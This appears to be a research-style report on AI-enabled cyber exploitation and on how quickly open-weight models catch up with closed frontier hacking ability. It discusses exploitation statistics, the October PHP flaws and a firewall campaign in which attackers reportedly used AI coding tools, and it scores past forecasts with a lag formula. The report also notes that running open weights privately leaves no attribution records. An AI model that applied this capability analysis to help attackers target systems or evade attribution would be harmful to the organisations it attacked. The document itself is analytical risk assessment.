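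Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* counted 495 flaws whose first confirmed attack came in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from 2.7% in late 2023. The share fell because the number of published flaws grew 45% from the previous six months, while the number of exploited ones grew only 10%.

Harm could grow even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed the same. If 1.4% also held for the 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of them. A simple count also leaves out how much damage each flaw does, and one flaw in a widely used program can do more than hundreds in obscure ones. The Verizon report cited by Tenable found that exploited flaws were the most common way into an organization, accounting for 31% of breaches.

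Evidence on how quickly attackers exploit new flaws is mixed. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days was about 200, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. IAPS reports a much larger drop, from an average of 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours in April 2026. An average for very recent flaws can be misleadingly short, because a flaw published in April could have been exploited by the end of April only if the attack came quickly. Garrity's median is longer partly because it includes old flaws that attackers first used in 2026.

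Flaws that defenders found with AI have not been especially dangerous so far. Of 1,061 such flaws in Garrity's data, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. He concludes that the evidence does not support the strongest claims about AI hacking. His figures can't settle the question, though, because they stop in June, before Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, and because they leave out any flaws that attackers found with AI and have kept secret.

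### The PHP flaws of October

The largest test of these fears came in October, with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Three teams of researchers had found them independently in August and September with the help of AI, according to Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Information about the flaws leaked on October 20, and the PHP Foundation released fixes the next day.

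Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on October 17, before the fixes were released. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the announcement and soon saw millions. Not all of this traffic was hostile. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that senders labeled about a third of some 250,000 early requests as defensive checks.

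Few of the attempts seem to have worked. On October 22, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). On October 26, the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but there were still no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Yet Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* reports that about a week after the disclosure, 32.5 million PHP services were still running a vulnerable version, and only about a quarter of those that reveal their version had installed a fix.

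By then, hackers whom researchers tentatively link to China had already taken over more than 25 Palo Alto Networks firewall and management servers, including some in a network affiliated with the US government. The takeovers happened on October 23 and 24. The security company Dream discovered the campaign, and Palo Alto Networks confirmed it on October 29, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*.

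The campaign also shows why mass attacks were difficult. The hackers had to prepare the exploit separately for nine versions of the firewall software and combine it with a flaw in Linux. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that the hackers selected 240 vulnerable devices and that only about 10% of their attempts succeeded. A model with that success rate would look unreliable in a test, but it was enough to get the hackers into a government-linked network. Dream found signs that they had used Claude Code and tools set up to work with DeepSeek and Kimi models, but how much the models contributed is unclear.

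Later reports did not change this assessment much. In late November, Infosecurity Magazine's commentary *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* still described the firewall campaign as the most serious documented intrusion. But the true number of victims could be considerably higher. One form of the attack can read passwords from a server's memory without leaving a trace, and thieves often use stolen passwords weeks later. A security specialist quoted in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* says confirmed break-ins usually emerge only after weeks or months.

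### EternalBlue and the difference between a tool and an ability

EternalBlue, an earlier hacking tool, spread much faster. It was a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online.

| Event | Date in 2017 | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft releases a fix | March 14 | 31 days before |
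| The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | April 14 | 0 |
| WannaCry, a ransomware attack, spreads worldwide | May 12 | 28 |
| NotPetya, a second destructive attack, begins | June 27 | 74 |

WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, as Xiao and colleagues note, and still infected large numbers of unprotected computers. NotPetya infected others 46 days later. The attackers didn't need the agency's skill because they could copy its finished tool. The tool was also reliable enough for WannaCry to spread between computers without human help, which the PHP exploits of 2026 could not do.

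Copying EternalBlue took minutes, but matching Mythos Preview requires a rival to train a model, which takes months and millions of dollars. So 28 days is a poor guide to how soon rivals will match a closed model, but a better guide to what could happen after someone publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model.

A copied model is more dangerous than a copied exploit in one way, because no single fix can disable a model that can write exploits for new flaws. Microsoft's fix made EternalBlue useless against every computer that installed it. But a copied model is less dangerous in another way, because it does nothing until someone pays for computing, chooses targets and turns its exploits into a working campaign.

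So far nothing like WannaCry has followed the release of a hacking-capable model. In an October 6 post on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. WannaCry came four weeks after the exploit it used was leaked. But investigators can trace attacks to a closed model partly through its developer's records, and an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines leaves no such records. The lack of attributed attacks is therefore weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for a closed model.

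## How well forecasts and past delays predicted the outcome

Criminals can download a hacking-capable model only after an open-weight developer has built one. In 2026 executives, officials and amateur forecasters estimated when that would happen. Enough of the dates they gave have passed to check their forecasts, along with older ones about GPT-4, AlphaFold 3 and the first reasoning models.

### More forecasts from 2026

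Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, estimated when the public would get a model as good at coding as Claude Mythos Preview. *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* required a model to equal Mythos Preview on at least three of five benchmarks, using scores from official leaderboards. The question would also be settled immediately if Anthropic released Mythos Preview or an equally capable successor.

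In April the traders' average forecast was July 25, and by May it had moved to September 4. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on June 9, which appears to meet the exception, so the April forecast was 46 days too late and the May forecast 87 days too late. The April traders did better than their average suggests, since they rated June the most likely month, at 32%, and gave a 49% chance of a release by the end of it. Their average was later because they also allowed for a wait until November or beyond. None of this is evidence about rivals, because Anthropic ended the wait itself.

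A second market did concern rivals. In February 2026, traders gave an 86% chance that an open-weight model would beat Claude Opus 4.5 before the end of the year (Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5*). The condition was easy to meet, because a lead in one major category was enough. In April, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on a set of four benchmarks.

Two people with inside knowledge estimated the gap in hacking ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leaders and could soon have skills like Mythos Preview's, according to Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source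 AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026). If we count both gaps from the announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7, China would catch up between October 2026 and April 2027 by Amodei's estimate, and open models would catch up between early September and early November 2026 by Strait's.

In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The line reached zero around December 3, 2026, but he explained why he doubted that result. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. The main exception was coding, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On December 3, the gap on Raschka's index was still 93 days.

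In July the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni told NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that a delay of ten months had shrunk to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". He gave no date, so we can't score his forecast. His figures also exaggerate the change, because he compared the top of AISI's estimate for most of 2025 (six to ten months) with the bottom of its estimate for July 2026 (four to seven months). The midpoints fell from eight months to five and a half.

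### Forecasts and outcomes

In the table, a negative error means the event came sooner than forecast. For forecasts with a range, the error is the distance from the nearest end of the range.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toews | late 2023 | Open model at GPT-4's level | after March 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| NMorrison's Metaculus question | early 2024 | Another model takes first place from GPT-4 | April 19, 2024 | March 26, 2024 | −24 days |
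| Forum commenter | November 2024 | Chinese replication of o1-preview, at least in part | March to September 2025 | January 20, 2025 | −51 days |
| BiopharmaTrend | late 2024 | Release of OpenFold3 | by December 31, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | +301 days |
| Metaculus | December 2024 | Open model at the frontier on January 1, 2025 | 15% | yes | sooner than expected |
| Manifold | February 2026 | Open model better than Opus 4.5 by the end of 2026 | 86% | April 2026 | none |
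| Graham, Anthropic | April 2026 | Another company matches Mythos Preview | October 2026 to October 2027 | July 9, 2026, nearly level on two tests | −90 days |
| Stamos | April 2026 | Open models catch up at finding bugs | about October 7, 2026 | November 4, 2026, on writing exploits | +28 days |
| Manifold | April 2026 | Public gets Mythos-level coding | July 25, 2026 | June 9, 2026, from Anthropic | −46 days |
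| Manifold | May 2026 | The same | September 4, 2026 | June 9, 2026, from Anthropic | −87 days |
| Amodei, Anthropic | May 2026 | China matches the most dangerous hacking skills | October 2026 to April 2027 | November 4, 2026, on one test | none |
| Strait, AISI | June 2026 | Open models match Mythos Preview | September to November 2026 | November 4, 2026, on one test | none |
| Dborin | mid-2026 | Open models close the gap | December 3, 2026 | still 93 days behind | later than forecast |

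Without the two rows that Anthropic settled itself, 11 forecasts remain. Rivals arrived sooner than forecast in four cases, later in three, and about when forecast in four. These results don't support the view that rivals usually arrive sooner than forecast.

Two of the four early arrivals are also weak evidence. Forecasters on NMorrison's question had probably already seen Claude 3 Opus, and the forum commenter wrote after DeepSeek had announced R1-Lite-Preview. A third depends on how "the frontier" is defined, since Metaculus counted an open model as at the frontier on January 1, 2025, although o1 was then about eight ECI points ahead.

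The assessment of three hacking forecasts depends on whether one result, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on ExploitBench, is enough to count as a match. If it isn't, then as of December 5, Stamos' forecast was at least 59 days too early, Strait's range had passed without a match, and Amodei's had not yet run out. The tally would then be four early, four late and two about right.

The claim fits closed rivals better than open-weight developers. Both forecasts about closed rivals, NMorrison's question and Graham's estimate, were too late. Of the nine forecasts about open-weight models, two were too late, three were too early and four were about right. Two forecasts are too few to establish a rule, but a difference between the groups would make sense, because closed rivals have taken a median of 103 days to match each new ECI record, compared with 220 days for open-weight developers.

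Traders also seem to have predicted well when an open model would match GPT-4. Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* lists related markets that gave a 12% chance of a match by June 2024 and an 83% chance by the end of that year. They therefore put most of the probability on the second half of 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B came out in July. The list is undated, so the traders may already have known about Llama 3.1.

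In a larger survey, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast the best scores that AI models would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the actual scores. The median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research tasks. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%, against an actual best of 80.9%) and too low on a test of using a computer (60%, against 72.6%).

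The forecasters' largest miss was on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges. They expected a top score of 62%, but the best model scored 82%. Some had focused on how hard the tasks were and had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. People may therefore underestimate AI progress in hacking in particular, though one benchmark in one year isn't enough to establish that.

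### Why forecasts missed

Some forecasters counted from the announcement as if rivals would start work that day. When Graham made his estimate, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. A rival that is halfway through a training run may need only weeks. This mistake matters less when the rival hasn't started. Meta built and published its copy of GPT-3 in less than seven months, but it started so late that the copy came 23 months after the original.

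Forecasters also focused on whether rivals could copy a system, when rivals only needed to match its performance. The Oxford student thought DeepMind had revealed too little for others to copy AlphaFold 2, but Baker's laboratory came close to its performance with a different design. BiopharmaTrend's forecast for OpenFold3, a copy of AlphaFold 3, was instead too optimistic. OpenFold3 came out 301 days later than predicted, and Boltz-1, a similar model, had already matched AlphaFold 3 on a broad set of tests. A replica usually depends on one or two groups, while many more could produce a match.

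Another cause is anchoring, the habit of starting from a familiar number and adjusting too little. In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 30 predictions about AI in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). One was how far open models would be behind closed ones in 2027. The question, as reproduced in Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, described a 24-month delay as "fairly consistent" since GPT-2. Its example was GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which were released only 16 months apart. The gap is close to 24 months only if we count from the end of GPT-4's training.

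The question also defined the delay differently from its own example. It asked for the lag at release, which for Llama was only 71 days in Raschka's analysis, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The 24-month figure did not much influence traders on Manifold, whose average forecast for 2027 is 9.3 months, with an even chance of more than six months and a 26% chance of more than a year.

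Traders in another market were much more pessimistic about open models. In April 2026 they gave a 75% chance that open models would stay at least a year behind until 2030 (Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*). That would require the gap to be at least a year in 2027, so the 75% is hard to reconcile with the 26% in the Carlini market. Part of the difference may come from how traders measure the gap. One participant wanted to include the months when companies use new models only internally, while another listed public releases since mid-2023 and found no gap longer than eight months. Both prices are weak evidence because few people traded in either market.

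Forecasts based on recent short delays can err in the other direction. Dborin assumed that the gap would keep shrinking at the same rate as it had since mid-2024, although the last few months of a gap are harder for followers to close than the first ten. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gives a more cautious forecast, with a 35 to 45% chance that an open-weight model takes first place on a major index at some point in 2027 and a 13% chance that open-weight models hold it for at least a quarter of the year. A typical lead lasts only about seven weeks, so holding first place that long would take an unusually long lead or several in succession.

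Forecasters may also have reasons to favor a particular answer. A company with a lead can attract customers by stressing how long it will last, as Altman did in India when he called competition hopeless. But a company that wants limits on chip exports or faster work on security may prefer to say that rivals are close. Mozilla, which advocates open models, published a report in September that put open models about four months behind, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. We can't tell from these interests alone whether a forecast will be too early or too late.

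Many forecasters also gave ranges that were too narrow. Carlini asked readers for 90% confidence intervals, which could be as wide as they liked. On one question about programming contests, the answers differed so much that at most half could be right. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports similar overconfidence on all the questions. Graham's range was a year wide, but OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview three months before that range began.

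### Which cases people remember

Uneven attention to past cases may partly explain the view that rivals always catch up sooner than expected. DeepSeek's R1 "shocked the world", according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. DeepSeek's app briefly passed ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and NVIDIA's share price fell almost 20% within days. But R1 lagged the first equally good closed model by 130 days, nearly twice the 71-day lag of Llama 3.1 405B six months earlier. R1 probably drew attention more for its low reported cost, Chinese origin and visible reasoning than for how quickly it caught up.

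Lambert observes that every four to six months, a new open-weight model restarts discussion of how close open models have come to the frontier. Kimi K3 did so in July 2026. Yet *On Kimi K3* reports that the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and estimates that it is about six months behind the frontier. *On Kimi K3* also criticizes R1's influence on all discussion of Chinese models.

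Kimi K3 did not contradict the forecasts that some people used it to question. Amodei's estimate was about hacking, and UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models at developing exploits. Five days before they published those results, Axios had noted that the model came out ten weeks after Amodei's estimate and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, which showed how quickly a lead could shrink.

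Slow cases are easier to overlook. Of the 324 open-weight models yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 set a new record for open models. The other 301 did not bring open models closer to the frontier, and few made headlines. Nobody seems to have surveyed which cases people remember, so the evidence for this bias is indirect. A fair test would list every forecast before the outcomes are known, including forecasts about models that never arrive.

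### A simple formula for the lag

Past delays can also give a forecast directly. Suppose a leader releases a model and a follower is $d$ points behind it on some scale. If the follower improves by $g$ points a month, it will catch up after $d/g$ months. If the leader's model is $J$ points better than the usual trend would predict, the follower has to gain those points too. The $d$ in the formula is then the ordinary gap, without the jump:

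$$\text{lag}=\frac{d}{g}+\frac{J}{g}$$

A follower that is normally 6 points behind and gains 1.2 points a month needs five months to reach the leader's current level. If the leader jumps 3.6 points, the follower needs another three months.

$g$ is the follower's own speed, so published lags are easy to misuse. scaling01 distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the present frontier. Most published lags are backward-looking. The two gaps are equal only if the follower now improves as fast as the leader did between the same two levels.

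Open models' current lag can differ from the time they need to reach closed models' present level, as in Mozilla's estimates. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months and that open models are 4.4 months, or 0.8 doublings, behind. Mozilla also estimates that open models double every 3.9 months, so they would need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level. If both rates continued, the gap would vanish in about 11 months, around July 2027. This projection relies on the same kind of extrapolation as Dborin's and is equally suspect.

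### The formula and Mythos Preview

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Because this estimate is in months, it can serve as $J/g$ if followers improve at the trend rate. For the ordinary gap, $d/g$, we can use AISI's figure of four to seven months for open-weight models.

| Follower | Ordinary gap | Jump | Forecast date | What happened |
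|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rival exactly on trend | 0 | 7 months | early November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol came within about a point on two tests on July 9 |
| Open-weight model | 4–7 months | 7 months | March to June 2027 | Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on one test on November 4 |

Both forecasts look too late. They implied that even a closed rival with no ordinary gap would need until November, but OpenAI was almost level four months earlier. The open-weight forecast was four to seven months too late if ExploitBench is a fair test. If it isn't, no open-weight model has caught up yet, and the forecast could still come true. With the full uncertainty range of Epoch AI's estimate, the open-weight forecast runs from November 2026 to December 2027, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived at the very start of that period.

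Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 6.9 months after Mythos Preview was announced. If Kimi K3.1 Pro really matched Mythos Preview, and the usual gap was four to seven months, the jump added zero to three months to the delay, much less than seven.

The jump may have added so little because rivals were about to make a similar one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Anthropic and OpenAI were both developing a new generation of much more capable models, mostly by scaling up or improving initial training. If so, OpenAI did not have to close the whole gap at its old pace after April. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research that it would not describe. A secret method would probably have delayed rivals longer, so GPT-5.6 Sol's quick arrival fits Greenblatt's explanation somewhat better.

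The formula can also be tested on general ability, using figures from the same article. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had been rising by about 15.7 points a year. They then rose by roughly 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, compared with the 2.6 points the trend predicted. The extra 5.4 points equal about four months of progress. Adding those months to the six-month lag that Epoch AI found under its strict rule gives a predicted match in February 2027. But in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which is newer and probably stronger than Mythos Preview, on a broad index. The forecast was again too late, by about three months. This test is rough, because the article's scores were read off a graph and Anthropic's scale includes its own internal benchmarks.

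The formula was more accurate for a smaller jump. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5, released on April 23, only two to three months ahead of the trend, so the formula gives a date between late October 2026 and February 2027 for an open-weight model to match it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out at the start of that window and scored slightly higher on ExploitBench than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a stronger model than GPT-5.5.

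### Where the formula fails

The formula treats progress as smooth, but developers release models at irregular intervals. On one index, yaroslavvb found lags at release from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days apart, so even a perfect estimate of the company's progress between releases could miss the date of a match by more than three months.

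The follower's speed can also change. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% in October, a much larger gain than any steady trend would suggest. Moonshot had not set out to improve its models' hacking ability. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw this ability rise steadily as it increased post-training, and traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

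Developers often have a model before they announce or release it, so it is hard to date when the leader first had an ability and when a rival matched it. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before the announcement. Counting from then, GPT-5.6 Sol's lag is 135 days instead of 93, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's is 253 instead of 211. Followers also hold models back. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to partners in June, so it had the ability before July 9. The formula can only forecast when a developer will be able to match a score, and the release may come much later or never.

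A developer can also choose how far behind to stay. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but according to Maier, outsiders can't check the comparison because Moonshot made it on an internal benchmark. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company wants to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what existing models can do. Removing the security data set the model back only a few weeks, but a developer could filter more heavily or wait longer. Governments could impose a delay too. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws.

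### AISI's warning about the newest models

In July AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month lag might not hold for the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. This was sound reasoning, because AISI had estimated $d/g$ from models released before those jumps and had no information about $J/g$.

Someone who ignored the warning would still have predicted the ExploitBench result well. Four to seven months after April 7 is early August to early November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out three days before that period ended. GLM-5.3 had already come close by September. The simple lag therefore gave a better date than the formula with the full jump added. But this is only one test, and both methods would have looked equally reasonable in April.

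The warning still applies to long attacks, which ExploitBench does not test. AISI could not tell whether open-weight models got stuck on its ranges because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a plan through a long attack. If the problem is mainly sustained planning, a high score on ExploitBench is weak evidence of when open-weight models will catch up on the ranges. Ten attempts by Kimi K3.1 Pro on each of AISI's two ranges would be a more direct test.
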